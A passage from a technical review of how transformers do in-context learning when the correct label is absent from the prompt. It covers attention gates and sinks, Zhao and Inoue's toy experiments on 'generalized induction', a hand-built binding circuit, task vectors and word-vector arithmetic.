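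The gate could increase attention to wrong labels, because it responds to repeated labels whether or not they are correct. If it lowered the sink's score by 1.75 in this example without changing the other scores, the sink's contribution would fall from 24 to about 4.2, and the share of attention on wrong labels would rise from 29% to 54%. In the Hinton prompt, where "Nurse" and "Painter" each occur once, the gate should stay closed and the readers should mostly attend to the sink. So two prompts that both lack the correct label could produce quite different attention patterns, depending only on whether the wrong labels repeat, though this too is untested.

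Gao and Gao studied a similar case in small transformers trained from scratch. For some models, half the training prompts repeated their labels and could be solved by retrieval. In the other half, no label repeated, and the correct answer was a random label absent from the demonstrations. Four of five training runs on this mixture succeeded, and all four models developed a gate. They preferred the matching label by about 9 nats when labels repeated but by only about 2 when they did not. Models trained only on prompts that retrieval could solve developed no gate. Training with absent labels therefore taught models to copy less, but it could not teach them to find the correct label, which was random.

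### Labels with meanings of their own

Invented labels also limit what the main experiments can show about absent ones. If "foo" never appears in the prompt, there is no reason why it should be the answer. "Researcher" is different, because the model knows the word and knows something about Geoffrey Hinton. Gao and Gao therefore ran a version with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences on those topics, and then exchanged the two words so that sentences about animals carried the label "food". In both versions they scored the label that the demonstrations call for. Half the sum of the two margins then measures how strongly the model follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words:

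$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2} \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}$$

In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives about 2.9 for the demonstrations ($R$) and 2.5 for word meaning ($P$). The other two models gave similar values.

The circuit carries $R$. When Gao and Gao replaced the output of all but 189 named heads at the final position, Qwen lost only 0.16 nats of $R$, with a wide margin of error. They needed a second search to find this set, because the 79 heads they had identified with arbitrary labels preserved only about 60% of the margin, even on arbitrary labels. They conclude that $P$ does not run through the circuit and depends on feedforward blocks outside it. Removing those blocks caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 nats with arbitrary ones. Since the loss with arbitrary labels means the removal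 also does some general damage, not all of the 3.8 nats can be attributed to word meaning.

The readers can only deliver labels that the prompt contains, so if the model predicts "Researcher" in the Hinton prompt, the support for that label probably comes from the kind of knowledge that $P$ measures. But both "animal" and "food" were in the prompt whenever Gao and Gao measured $P$. Their experiment shows that a model's knowledge of words can influence its choice between labels in the prompt, but not how the demonstrations would direct that knowledge to an absent label.

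Cho, Kato and colleagues tested natural labels with the correct one absent. They selected prompts from their six datasets in which no demonstration had the query's label, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped to 33.4%, about the level of random guessing. When they cut all attention from the query's colon to the label tokens, accuracy rose to 56.4%. In Falcon 7B it rose from 27.4% to 56.7%. In both models most of the gain appeared only when they cut the last quarter of the layers as well. This is consistent with heads that read labels delivering mainly wrong answers when the right one is absent. The label tokens may still have passed on something useful, but on balance reading them lowered accuracy. Two of the six datasets have only two classes, which probably made the harm look larger than it would be with more varied labels.

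Cho, Kato and colleagues also report a single case that breaks this pattern. They gave Llama 3 70B three people labeled "Researcher", "Singer" and "Politician", followed by "Michael Jordan". In the layer with the most induction heads, the query's position attended mostly to the attention sink and little to the label tokens. Among the four candidate labels, the probability of "Athlete" was 1.00, up from 0.89 without demonstrations, so the demonstrations apparently helped a little even though these heads hardly attended to them. Cho, Kato and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses a different process when the label is absent. In the toy model that Zhao and Inoue trained later, most of the attention went to a label token instead.

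## The toy experiment behind the term "generalized induction"

Cho, Kato and colleagues left the unseen-label setting to future work. Zhao and Inoue returned to it five months later in a four-page paper for the March 2025 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They treat the Hinton prompt as a case of *attribute resolution*, in which the demonstrations indicate which of the query's attributes to report and the model supplies the answer from what it learned in training. To find out how a transformer might do this, they trained small models on artificial data, where they knew every attribute of every input.

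### One prompt, built by hand

An input in these data is a vector of 256 numbers that encodes 16 attributes, with a block of 16 numbers for each. Every attribute has 16 possible values, and each value corresponds to a cluster of points:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{16} U_j a_j, \qquad a_j \sim \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\, 0.1 I)$$

Here $a_j$ is the block for attribute $j$, $U_j$ puts the block in its place in $x$, and $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cluster for value $k$. Zhao and Inoue draw the centres at random with a variance of 3 in each dimension. Two centres are typically almost 10 apart, while a point usually lies about 1.3 from its own centre, so the values are easy to tell apart and noise can cause few errors.

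Each task is to give the value of one attribute, which makes 16 possible tasks. If every task had its own labels, the model could identify the task from a single label and ignore the demonstrations' inputs. To prevent this, Zhao and Inoue divide the tasks into four groups of four and use the same 16 labels for every task in a group, making 64 labels in all. Ordinary language has the same ambiguity. The label "France" might be a person's country of birth or country of residence, and a reader has to look at the people in the list to know which.

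Suppose the task is to report attribute 7. It belongs to the second group, attributes 5 to 8, which uses labels 16 to 31, so value 1 has label 16, value 2 has label 17, and so on. The example below leaves out the other twelve attributes because they don't affect the answer.

| | Attribute 5 | Attribute 6 | Attribute 7 | Attribute 8 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 24 |
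| Demonstration 2 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| Demonstration 3 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 30 |
| Demonstration 4 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| Query | 2 | 13 | 11 | 6 | ? |

The labels alone narrow the answer from 64 possibilities to 16. The query's values narrow it further to four candidates: 17, 28, 26 and 21. To choose among them, the model has to compare a demonstration's label with its input. Label 24 means value 9, and in the first demonstration only attribute 7 has that value. The query's value for attribute 7 is 11, so the answer is label 26, which is not in the prompt. Two of the wrong candidates, 17 and 21, are in the prompt, so a model could copy one of them by mistake.

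Each label's vector is also random, so label 26 doesn't resemble value 11. The model has to learn during training that they belong together.

Zhao and Inoue did not exclude the correct label from the demonstrations. They reasoned that a model trained only on unseen-label prompts might learn to answer with whatever labels the prompt lacks. In the example, that trick would rule out 17 and 21 and leave an even chance between 26 and 28. With random sampling, each demonstration has the correct label with probability 1/16, so the correct label appears somewhere in a four-demonstration prompt with probability

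$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.23$$

They generated the validation data in the same way, so their accuracies are for a mix of about 77% unseen-label prompts and 23% ordinary ones. They don't report accuracy separately for either kind.

### The one-layer model

The default model has a single attention layer with one head, no feedforward block, and an output layer that scores the 64 labels. Zhao and Inoue trained it with plain gradient descent on 819,200 sequences in batches of 128, for roughly 175,000 steps, or about 27 passes through the data.

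Its accuracy levelled off at roughly a third. (The paper reports accuracies only as curves, so this and later values are approximate.) Guessing among all 64 labels would give 1.6%, and guessing within the right group 6.3%. Zhao and Inoue also trained one model without demonstrations and another with every input replaced by zeros. Almost inevitably, both did worse than the standard model. Without demonstrations, the query's 16 values are all possible answers, so even an ideal model would be right only about 12% of the time. When the inputs are all zeros, no model could beat a guess within the group.

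Models given 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 demonstrations ended up with similar accuracies. Zhao and Inoue explain this by saying that one demonstration nearly specifies the attribute. It does, since each of the three other attributes in the group has only a 1/16 chance of fitting the same label. A model that made full use of one demonstration would be right about 92% of the time, and one that made full use of four would almost never be wrong. But a model with an accuracy of one third is failing to use most of this information, so the fact that more demonstrations barely help it needs a different explanation.

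Two simple strategies help to find one. The calculations are not in the paper, but they follow from its design.

The first strategy is to copy or guess. The model copies the correct label whenever the prompt contains it, and otherwise guesses among the labels of the group that the prompt lacks. If $n$ of the 16 labels are missing, the correct one is among them with probability $n/16$, and the guess then succeeds with probability $1/n$. Guessing therefore always adds 1/16, and with $k$ demonstrations the accuracy is

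$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^k + \tfrac{1}{16}$$

In the second strategy, the model uses the labels only to identify the task group. It then picks one of the query's four values in that group, without knowing which attribute matters. It picks the right attribute a quarter of the time, and a wrong attribute happens to have the same value in one case out of 16:

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.30$$

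If two or more of the four attributes share a value, that value is more likely to be correct, and choosing it raises the accuracy to 0.34. No model can do better without relating the demonstrations' inputs to their labels.

| Demonstrations | Correct label in the prompt | Copy or guess | Task group only | Full use of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.13 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.18 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.99 |
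| 4 | 23% | 0.29 | 0.30–0.34 | over 0.99 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.30–0.34 | over 0.99 |
| 12 | 54% | 0.60 | 0.30–0.34 | over 0.99 |

With four demonstrations, the first two strategies score almost the same, so the default experiment cannot distinguish them, but the other rows can. A copying model would improve from 0.13 to 0.60 as demonstrations were added, while the measured curves stay close together. Knowledge of the task group predicts both the level and the flatness of the measured curves.

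A single layer can carry out this second strategy by adding scores. Attention to any label token can raise the scores of the 16 labels in its group, and the query's own vector can raise the scores of the labels that fit its values. The highest totals go to labels that are in the group and fit the query. The model doesn't need to match each input to its label, which would normally take an earlier layer. Because a model can reach the one-layer accuracy without identifying which attribute the task is about, that result is weaker evidence for attribute resolution than it looks.

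### Finding the right group of labels

Zhao and Inoue give direct evidence that the model identifies the group, an operation they call *label space identification*. They plotted the scores of all 64 labels for single example inputs. With ordinary demonstrations, the 16 labels of the correct group stood out. These labels also stood out when the inputs were all zeros, so the labels in the prompt were enough. Without demonstrations, the model could not identify the group.

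The output layer holds one vector for each label. When the 64 vectors are reduced to two dimensions, they form clear clusters that match the four groups. The model never receives a list of the groups, so it apparently learned them from which labels occur together in prompts. Identifying the group from the labels in a prompt works just as well when the correct label is missing, because any label from the group is enough.

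### Values the model has never met

In another test, Zhao and Inoue gave the one-layer model inputs built from newly drawn cluster centres. Its accuracy fell to about that of guessing within the group. They had expected this, since the model cannot match a label to a value it was never given before, and they take it as a sign that performance in the unseen-label setting depends on knowledge stored in the weights.

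No model could have done better on most of these prompts, because when a value is new and its label is missing, neither the weights nor the demonstrations connect the two. On the rest, a model could copy the label of a demonstration that shares one of the query's values in the task group. A model that did this when possible and otherwise guessed would be right about 20% of the time, even with new values. The one-layer model stayed near 6%, so it was not doing this either.

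Zhao and Inoue report this test only for the one-layer model, not for the larger model whose attention pattern led to the term "generalized induction".

### The jump in the larger model

Zhao and Inoue then compared models with one or two layers and one or eight heads, and trained them about four times as long. The heads in a layer split 288 dimensions (256 for the input and 32 for its position), so eight heads have no more parameters than one. Three of the four models ended with nearly equal accuracies. The accuracy of the model with two layers and eight heads plateaued for a while, then rose abruptly to about 0.6.

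Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, notes that in-context learning often appears abruptly during training, in networks of different sizes and on different tasks. The models of Singh and colleagues also showed a jump when they learned to copy, so the jump alone does not show that this model had learned anything other than copying.

Its final accuracy is better evidence. At 0.6, it is well above the 0.34 that a model can reach from the task group and the query, so the larger model must have related the demonstrations' inputs to their labels. It must also have got many unseen-label prompts right. If $a$ is its overall accuracy and it answered every ordinary prompt correctly, its accuracy on unseen-label prompts would be

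$$\frac{a - 0.2275}{0.7725}$$

For $a = 0.6$ this is about 48%. Any mistakes on ordinary prompts would make the true figure higher, so 48% is a lower bound. The estimate depends on an overall accuracy read from a curve. An accuracy of 0.55 would give 42%, and 0.65 would give 55%.

A combination of copying and guessing could come fairly close to this. A model could copy the correct label whenever the prompt contains it, and otherwise take the query's four candidate labels, rule out those that appear in the prompt, and pick the most common of the rest. It would be right on about 41% of unseen-label prompts and 54% of all prompts. The larger model seems to have done better, but the margin is small enough that exact accuracies would be useful. The comparison also favours copying, because it assumes the model can tell when the prompt contains the correct label. In the worked example, the query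 shares a value with labels 17 and 21, and a model has to know which attribute matters to recognise both matches as coincidences. A model that knows this can usually find the answer without copying.

So the larger model probably resolves attributes to some extent, even without the correct label. But it is far from perfect, since four demonstrations almost always contain enough information to identify the attribute.

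### Where the query attended

Zhao and Inoue plotted the attention weights from the final position, where the model makes its prediction, for one input with an unseen label. They did this for the fully trained one-layer model and for the larger model before and after its jump. In the one-layer model, and in the larger model before the jump, the final position attended mainly to the demonstrations' inputs $x_i$. After the jump, it attended mainly to a single label token $y_i$.

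Classic induction heads also attend from the query to a label, but here the label could not be the answer. Zhao and Inoue therefore conclude that the larger model uses a different mechanism, which resembles induction and is more accurate, and they call it "essentially novel, or generalized induction".

They describe the attention weights as "information flow", which is more than the weights show. In the one-layer model, the position of an $x_i$ contains only the raw input and its place in the sequence, and the data generator draws inputs without regard to the task. Taken alone, these positions contain no information about which attribute to report. The model can learn the task group only from the label tokens, which received less attention. So in this very experiment, the tokens with the largest weights were not the ones that identified the task group. (Before the jump, the larger model could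 have been different, because its first layer may have moved label information to later inputs.)

There is also a more ordinary explanation for the attention to a label after the jump. Training rewards copying on the 23% of prompts that contain the correct label, so the model may have learned an attention head that attends to labels that fit the query. In the worked example, such a head could attend to label 17 because the query's value for attribute 5 is 2. That match is useless because the task is about attribute 7, but the attention pattern would look just like the one Zhao and Inoue describe. By the design of the data, 53% of unseen-label prompts contain at least one label that fits one of the query's three irrelevant values in the task group, so it is hard to rule out a false match from a single input.

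Zhao and Inoue do not report how often the pattern occurred, or whether the model answered this particular input correctly. They also made no interventions. Blocking attention to the chosen label, or replacing what the head read there, could have shown whether the answer depended on it. Their results support two separate claims, that the larger model answers many unseen-label prompts correctly and that on one such prompt it attended mainly to a label. Generalized induction is a proposal for how such attention could produce the correct answers. Zhao and Inoue present it as preliminary and call for further study.

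In the doctoral thesis *The Mechanistic Basis of In-context Learning* (2026), Zhao attributes performance on unseen labels to the removal of irrelevant information from the query's representation. The thesis summary does not mention generalized induction.

### A similar experiment with more measurements

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on a closely related problem and measured more of what happened inside it. Their data contain 64 kinds of item and three tasks. Each task assigns one of 32 labels to every item. A prompt shows four items with their labels under one task, followed by a fifth, different item whose label the model must predict. The correct label can still appear in the prompt by coincidence, because there are more items than labels. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small feedforward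 network that outputs the label.

The model went through three phases.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the first layer does | What the second layer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself |
| 2 | about 75% | The query attends to the labels | The query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its own item | The query attends to the labels |

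In the first phase, the model ignores the demonstrations and chooses among the labels that the three tasks assign to the query. In the second, it uses the demonstrations' labels but not their items. In the third, the first layer combines each item with its label, and the query attends to the combined pairs.

So this model attended to labels in two quite different ways, and only the second involved item–label pairs. To tell them apart, Minegishi and colleagues measured attention throughout training. If $p_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and the query is at position 9, two of their measures are

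$$\text{label attention} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{9,2k}, \qquad \text{pairing} = \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{2k,2k-1}$$

The first measure adds up the query's attention to the four labels, and the second averages each label's attention to its own item. Both changed when the accuracy did. Zhao and Inoue do not report the second measure. Their larger model performed too well to have ignored the pairing of inputs with labels, so it may contain something like the phase 3 circuit. However, the attention from its final position is not enough to confirm this.

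The second phase also bears out Zhao and Inoue's worry about training only on prompts without the correct label. Minegishi and colleagues examined it in a simplified version with two tasks, in which the correct label never appeared in the prompt. The query then has two possible labels, one for each task, and if one of them is in the prompt, the other must be right. With $K$ items and as many labels, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model otherwise has to guess between the two. The predicted accuracy is

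$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models that could use only the phase 2 attention pattern matched the prediction almost exactly. They had learned to treat a label's presence in the prompt as evidence against it, the reverse of copying. The same trick would not help much in Zhao and Inoue's data, where the correct label often does appear in the prompt.

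Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the attention patterns mattered by training models restricted to one phase's pattern. Each model levelled off at that phase's accuracy, and the one restricted to the phase 3 pattern reached 100% almost at once. This shows that the phase 3 pattern is sufficient for the task and that finding it is the slow part of training. The experiment is a stronger test than a plot of attention, but it does not show how removing the pattern would affect a model trained without this restriction.

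Zhao and Inoue call multi-head attention essential for in-context learning because their two-layer model with one head did no better than a one-layer model. In Minegishi and colleagues' experiment, however, one head per layer was enough for perfect accuracy. Additional heads made the improvement smoother. With two heads, one continued to ignore the demonstrations while the other learned to use the pairs. The difference between the papers may come from the data. Minegishi and colleagues' model has to learn only 64 items under three tasks, and it has a feedforward network in which to store the answers. Zhao and Inoue's inputs can have $16^{16}$ combinations of values, so their model has to recognise the attributes separately. Their single-head model may also have needed more training.

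Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the same sequence in GPT2-XL, using 872 film-review prompts with two demonstrations each. Averaged over the heads in each layer, attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in the early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was strongest in the middle and later layers. They did not exclude the correct label from these prompts, so ordinary copying could produce the same pattern.

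## What a label token could pass on when the answer is absent

After its accuracy jumped, Zhao and Inoue's larger model attended mainly to a label token that could not be the answer. That token may have passed to the query the set of labels that the task allows, the identity of the task, or the label's own vector, which later steps would then shift towards the right answer. It may also have passed nothing useful.

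A prompt about countries can separate the label space from the task, which the prompt about occupations cannot do because only one fact about Hinton is an occupation. Hinton comes from Britain and made his career in Canada. After "Marie Curie: Poland, Pablo Picasso: Spain, Geoffrey Hinton:", the correct label is "Britain". If the labels for Curie and Picasso are both "France" instead, the correct label is "Canada".

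| What moves from "Poland" to the query | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|
| The label space ("the answer is a country") | Choose among the countries it links to Hinton |
| The task ("the label is the country of birth") | Look up where Hinton was born |
| The label's own vector ("Poland") | Shift it to "Britain", if something supplies the shift |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Rely on other positions |

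One could describe generalized induction as copying an association between a label and its input. Of the four things a label token could pass on, only the task fits that description. Even then, the query receives a rule for reading its own attributes instead of an answer.

### The label space

A head can pass on the label space just by averaging label vectors. Suppose the vector of every country is the sum of a part that all countries share and a part of its own. Half of "Poland" plus half of "Spain" then contains the shared part in full and each country's own part at half strength. This average favours all countries over other words, including countries that the prompt does not mention. (The random label vectors in the toy data have no such shared part.)

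Minegishi and colleagues measured how accurate a model can be using labels alone. They shuffled the labels among the demonstrations in a prompt, so that every label was still present but most followed the wrong item. Accuracy on the shuffled prompts rose when the query began to attend to labels, which happened before the model learned to pair labels with items. They suggest that similar circuits explain why random labels do little harm to language models' accuracy. This is plausible, but the shuffling experiment used only the small model.

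In the prompt about countries, the label space leaves both "Britain" and "Canada" as possible answers. In the toy data it leaves up to four candidates, too many to explain the larger model's accuracy. Identifying the label space doesn't use the demonstrations' inputs, so it involves no association between labels and inputs.

### A two-layer circuit that finds the task

To choose between "Britain" and "Canada", a model has to relate "Poland" to Marie Curie. The circuit described here does the equivalent for the toy data, where four attributes, each with 16 values, share 16 labels. The circuit is a hypothesis about the trained model, constructed by hand from the design of the data. Zhao and Inoue's measurements neither confirm it nor rule it out.

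Let $v_j(x)$ be the value of attribute $j$ in the input $x$, and let $v(y)$ be the value that the label $y$ stands for.

1. *Bind.* In the first layer, each label position attends to its own input and compares the two. It stores a mark for every attribute that could explain the label:

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_j(x_i) = v(y_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

2. *Carry.* In the second layer, the query's position reads the marks and keeps only the attributes that every demonstration allows, those with $\prod_i m_{ij} = 1$.
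3. *Read out.* The model gives the label for the query's own value, $v_j(x_q)$, of the attribute that is left.

Here is an example with two demonstrations.

| | Attribute 5 | Attribute 6 | Attribute 7 | Attribute 8 | Label | Marked attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 24 (value 9) | 5 and 7 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 30 (value 15) | 7 |
| Query | 2 | 13 | 11 | 6 | ? | |

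Only attribute 7 has a mark from both demonstrations. The query's value for it is 11, so the answer is label 26, which the prompt does not contain.

Since each of the three wrong attributes fits a label by coincidence one time in 16, one demonstration leaves $3/16 \approx 0.19$ of them on average. With $k$ demonstrations the average falls to

$$\frac{3}{16^k}$$

which is about 0.012 for two demonstrations and 0.00005 for four.

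The marks depend only on the demonstrations, so the model can compute them before it reaches the query. To compute them, it must associate a label with its input, for example label 24 with an input that has a 9 in attribute 7. The query position needs only the information that attribute 7 matters, so the circuit can copy this from a label position without copying the 9 or the 24.

### Building the circuit from attention alone

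Binding and reading out both require the model to combine two pieces of information in a way that addition cannot. A feedforward block could do this, but Zhao and Inoue's models have none, so the softmax has to. It can if different heads test different attributes.

One construction assigns each of the eight heads two attributes from different task groups. In the first layer, a head attends from a label position to the input if the input's value matches the label, and writes a mark. Otherwise it attends to the label's own position and writes nothing. In the second layer, the corresponding head attends from the query to any label that lacks that mark. If every label has the mark, the head attends to the query's own position and writes the query's value as a candidate answer. Heads that attend to a label can write that label's group, which rules out the 48 labels of the other groups.

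The circuit is small enough to fit in the model. Two attributes take up 32 of each head's 36 dimensions, leaving four for position. The circuit also needs several heads and two layers, a combination that only the most accurate of the four models had. In the second layer, seven of the eight heads would typically attend to labels. This broadly agrees with the paper's attention plots, except that the circuit would usually spread its attention over several labels, while the plotted attention went mainly to one. A trained model might attend mainly to one label because a single demonstration nearly identifies the attribute.

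### Why one layer cannot bind

As in the classic induction circuit, a label position contains no information about the preceding input until an earlier layer puts it there. A first-layer head can read both the input and label positions, but it can only add their contents together.

A smaller problem shows why adding is not enough. Suppose there are only two attributes, A and B, and a single demonstration. The query has value 3 for A and 4 for B.

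| Demonstration's values (A, B) | Label | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | Report A | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | Report B | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | Report B | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | Report A | 3 |

With one attention head and an output layer that only takes weighted sums, the model prefers 3 to 4 exactly when

$$p(x) + r(y) > 0$$

where $p$ depends on the demonstration's input and $r$ on its label. (Both may also depend on the query, which is the same in all four rows. The softmax divides everything by a positive total, so it does not affect the sign.) The two rows with answer 3 require $p(1,2) + r(1)$ and $p(2,1) + r(2)$ to be positive, so the four terms together must be positive. The two rows with answer 4 contain the same four terms and require their total to be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements.

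The proof does not cover a single layer with eight heads, because each head divides by its own total. In Zhao and Inoue's experiment, though, the eight-head model did no better than one with a single head.

### Evidence for binding

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical support for the binding step. They analysed transformers with linear attention on regression problems, in which every prompt has a hidden matrix $W$, the labels are $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model must predict $Wx_q$ for the query $x_q$. When inputs and labels occupy separate positions, there are solutions in which the first layer moves each $x_i$ to the position of its $y_i$ and the remaining layers work on the combined pairs.

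The theorem restricts the form of the weights and shows that the training loss flattens out at solutions of this kind. It does not prove that training reaches them, but the weights of the models that Dong and colleagues trained had the predicted structure. Models that received inputs and labels separately performed worse than models with the same number of layers that received them already paired, but better than such models with one layer fewer. So pairing seems to use up part of a layer.

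von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had already reported that trained transformers first convert incoming tokens into a form that later layers can use for regression. Their explanation of those later layers shows why pairs are useful. If a linear model starts from zero and takes one step of gradient descent (a small adjustment of its weights that reduces the error) on $N$ demonstrations, with step size $\eta$, its prediction for the query is

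$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

One layer of linear attention can compute this sum if each position holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The key supplies $x_i$ for comparison with the query, and the value supplies $y_i$.

This looks much like an induction head that matches by similarity, but it can produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. If 1 goes with 2 and 3 goes with 6, a weighted sum of the labels 2 and 6 can give the correct 4 for an input of 2. This works for numbers, but no mixture of "Poland" and "Spain" makes "Britain". The work on regression therefore supports the binding step but doesn't fully explain absent labels.

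In the task that Minegishi and colleagues designed, the labels are separate classes, so blending them does not help. Their final circuit begins with the same pairing of items and labels. To compare it with ordinary copying, they trained the same kind of model on a single task in which the query's item always appeared among the demonstrations. The first layer still paired items with labels, but the second layer attended strongly to the matching pair. With three tasks and the query's item absent from the demonstrations, the second layer drew on the pairs together. The two circuits share a first layer but use its output differently, which is a good reason to call the three-task circuit a generalization of the copying circuit.

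The pairing also appeared when the researchers added feedforward blocks to both layers, and when they trained the model to predict every label in the prompt. But they measured attention and accuracy, which do not show exactly what the query takes from the pairs. It could be a mark for the task, as in the hand-built circuit, or information about individual pairs that the feedforward network combines with the query.

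### Task vectors

A different line of work looks for a representation of the task at the end of the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) argues that in-context learning often compresses the demonstrations $S$ into a single *task vector* $\theta(S)$, which then determines what the model does with the query. A researcher can take the activation at the last arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and insert it at the arrow of "big →". The model can then give the opposite of "big" even though the second prompt has no demonstrations. Todd and colleagues introduced a closely related method called "function vectors".

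When Dong and colleagues inserted a task vector into Llama-13B, the model's average accuracy on prompts without demonstrations rose from 10% to 72%. These prompts contain no labels to copy, and the vector works for inputs that were not in the prompt it came from, so it must carry something more general than an answer.

This is good evidence that one vector can steer the model towards a task, but not that the vector's content came from label tokens. Attention may have combined information from the inputs, the labels and the template by the last arrow. The vector also doesn't always need to encode the task in the narrow sense. For a task such as naming capitals, "the answer is a capital city" is enough once the model knows that the query is Egypt. A vector that held only the label space would be enough for such a test, but not for choosing between "Britain" and "Canada".

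Dong and colleagues traced how information moves through a language model, using the kind of saliency score that Wang and colleagues had used. At layer 10, each label drew information mainly from its own demonstration. At layer 12, the final arrow drew information broadly from the labels. Inserting a task vector worked best at layer 13. This order is consistent with label positions first binding the demonstrations and then supplying the task, but it does not show what they supply.

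Dong and colleagues also found a limit to what one task vector can represent. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single artificial demonstration, a weighted sum of the real ones. A linear model that learns from one demonstration can produce outputs along only one line. If such a model has to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both vectors must lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Turning $y$ back into $x$ then requires $c^2 = 1$, so the model can do both only when $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

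They tested this on Llama-7B with prompts of ten demonstrations that mixed a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each table cell gives the accuracy with the demonstrations, followed by the accuracy with a task vector in their place.

| Task | One direction | The reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
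| Present tense and gerund | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

In the mixed letter task, the vector still led the model to the right letter but not the right case. Algebraically, antonyms are the exception if the model represents opposites roughly as $x$ and $-x$. The model solves the letter task perfectly with the full prompt, so the demonstrations must provide more information than this one vector. A single vector would be enough for the toy data, because the requested attribute stays the same throughout each prompt.

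### Shifting a vector towards the answer

If the query received the vector for "Poland" itself, something would have to turn it into "Britain". The usual model for such a step is the arithmetic of word vectors, in which Athens − Greece + China comes out close to Beijing. For a demonstration $x_i, y_i$ and a query $x_q$, the same sum can be grouped in two ways:

$$y_i + (x_q - x_i) \;=\; x_q + (y_i - x_i)$$

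On the left, the model starts from the label and adds the difference between the two inputs. On the right, it starts from the query and adds the difference between a label and its input, which serves as a task vector. Getting the correct sum doesn't show which method a model uses. Only the right-hand difference could be available at the label position, because the left-hand one requires the query, which comes later.

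The best evidence from a language model favours starting from the query. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT2-Medium a question about the capital of France with its answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output matrix after every layer to see which word it would predict. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and became "Warsaw" at layer 19. The feedforward block in layer 19 made the change by adding a vector to the residual stream.

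They then tested whether this vector works for other countries. In nonsense prompts that repeated "table mug free China", they replaced the output of the later feedforward blocks with the vector from the Poland prompt, and "Beijing" rose in the ranking. The vector carries a usable but imperfect function. Across many countries, it raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third and made it the top prediction in 21% of cases. The corresponding vector for capitalizing words succeeded in 54% of cases, and the one for forming past tenses in only 8%.

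Merullo and colleagues found this process when the answer was missing from the prompt. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared without "Poland" first. They confirmed the difference by removing feedforward blocks. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 blocks lowered accuracy by 17% on a task whose answer was in the prompt. On a version that required capitalizing the answer's first letter, it lowered accuracy by 73%, to almost nothing.

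In these experiments, the model transforms the vector for the query's subject, "Poland", and never starts from the label "Paris". Merullo and colleagues suggest that attention heads first copy the query's subject to the final position. Their experiments do not establish how the demonstration leads the feedforward blocks to apply the right function, and a label token could contribute to that step.

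Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, offer a theory of how it might. They assume that each task has a direction $a$ and that each pair of words within it shares a direction $b$ or its opposite. Without noise, an input and its label are

$$x = 0.1a \pm b, \qquad y = a \pm b$$

Averaging the labels in a prompt keeps their shared part, $a$, and tends to cancel $b$. The arithmetic again starts from the query. If the query is $0.1a + b$, adding $a$ gives $1.1a + b$. The correct label, $a + b$, is the closest of the model's word vectors when they are scaled to equal length.

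In this model every task has its own direction $a$, so the labels alone identify the task and no binding is needed. The theory therefore explains the label space better than it explains the toy data, where four tasks share their labels. It also relies heavily on the assumption that a label is its input plus a fixed direction.

Bu and colleagues prove that a model can learn to extract $a$ cleanly by training on sentences that name the relation, such as questions with answers. Training on lists of inputs and labels also teaches the attention layer to pass on $b$, which belongs to particular words. In their simulation, the error after this training stayed at about 20%. When the answer is absent from the prompt, copying a label's specific content interferes with predicting it.

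Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested vector arithmetic on Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. With the model's raw activations, it found the right word in only 47% of cases. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first passed the activations through the weights of 80 concept induction heads, which select information about meaning. The test was fairly lenient because it looked for the nearest vector only among the task's own words.

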